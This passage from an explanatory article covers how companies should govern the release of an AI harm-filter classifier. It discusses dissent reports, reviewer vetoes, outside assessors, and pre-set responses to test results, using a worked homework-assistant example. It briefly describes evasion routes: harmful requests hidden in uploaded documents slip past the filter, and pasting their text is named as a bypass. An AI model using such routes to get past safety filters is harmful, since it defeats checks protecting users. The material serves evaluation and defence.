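Someone also needs the authority to reject the classifier. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's September guidelines, describes a dissent report, in which a team member who did not write the safety argument looks for flaws in it. Each senior reviewer can then veto the training run, and auditors get enough access to verify the argument. In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, may publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can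 ask it to remove confidential information. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised.

### One classifier, six results

Before they see any results, the people who decide on release should write down how they will respond to each possible one. Several AI companies already do something like this for whole models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards prove inadequate. Without conditions set in advance, a team that has spent a year on a classifier will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

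Suppose a company has built a harm filter for a homework assistant. It wants to offer the assistant in English and Spanish and let students upload documents. The company fixed the second and fourth columns of this table before testing.

| Evidence | Requirement | Result | If the filter misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of examples labelled acceptable | Upper end of 95% interval at most 5% | 6 wrong in 400 (interval 0.7% to 3.2%) | Correct the labels and retrain |
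| Accuracy lost when the two labels swap writing styles | At most 5 points | 3 points | Stop |
| Recall on the worst of eight withheld families | At least 90% | 61% (harmful requests inside uploaded documents) | Close that route, or stop |
| Recall on the independent corpus | At least 85% | 276 of 300 (92%) | Stop |
| False rejects on the independent corpus, by language | At most 1% in each | English 6 of 4,500 (0.13%), Spanish 14 of 500 (2.8%) | Collect new data for that language |
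| Uses of the sealed tests | At most 3 | 2 | Collect a new sealed test |

The filter meets four of the six requirements. The false-reject rate for the two languages combined, 0.4%, would have hidden the Spanish result.

The recall on uploaded documents is too low to be bad luck. The filter caught 122 of 200, and the 95% interval runs from 54% to 67%. The company controls whether students can upload anything, so its rule allows it to release the assistant without uploads. But a student could paste the same text into an ordinary message, so the company should test the filter on messages containing the text of the 78 documents it missed. If many of them still get through, turning off uploads does not solve the problem, and the rule requires the company to stop.

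Approving a classifier only for a narrower use does not work when the adversary chooses the method of attack and the developer can't prevent it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a verifier against attacks that limited the largest change to any part of a picture. On CIFAR-10, about 57% of pictures altered this way still got past it, and about 96% got past when an unfamiliar attack limited the total change instead. Approving that verifier for the first kind of attack alone would be pointless, since forgers don't have to respect the limit and 57% is already far too many.

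The 95% interval for the Spanish false-reject rate is 1.7% to 4.6%, entirely above the 1% limit, so testing more Spanish requests would probably only confirm the problem. The company should collect ordinary requests from Spanish-speaking students, add some to the training set as acceptable examples, and keep the rest for testing.

If the pasted documents are caught, the company can release the assistant in English without uploads, but it must first recalculate the results for that narrower use. Suppose 240 of the 300 harmful requests in the independent corpus were typed in English and the filter caught 226 of them, or 94%. The lowest recall among the other seven withheld families was 93%, so the filter still meets every requirement. But if one request in 1,000 is harmful, only about 41% of the filter's rejections will be correct, for the reason given in the previous section's base-rate example.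 When the filter rejects a request, the assistant should therefore ask the student to rephrase it, and the company should never close an account because of a rejection alone.

Some results would have stopped the release. If recall on the independent corpus had been 70%, the company could not have traced the misses to any one route or language, so narrowing the filter's use would not have helped. A 20-point drop when the writing styles were swapped would also have stopped it, because the filter's other scores would then have depended on a stylistic cue that real users might not reproduce.

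To bring back uploads, the company will have to train on harmful documents and withhold a new family from training in their place. The sealed tests have one use left, so the company should finish its work on both uploads and Spanish before it opens them again.
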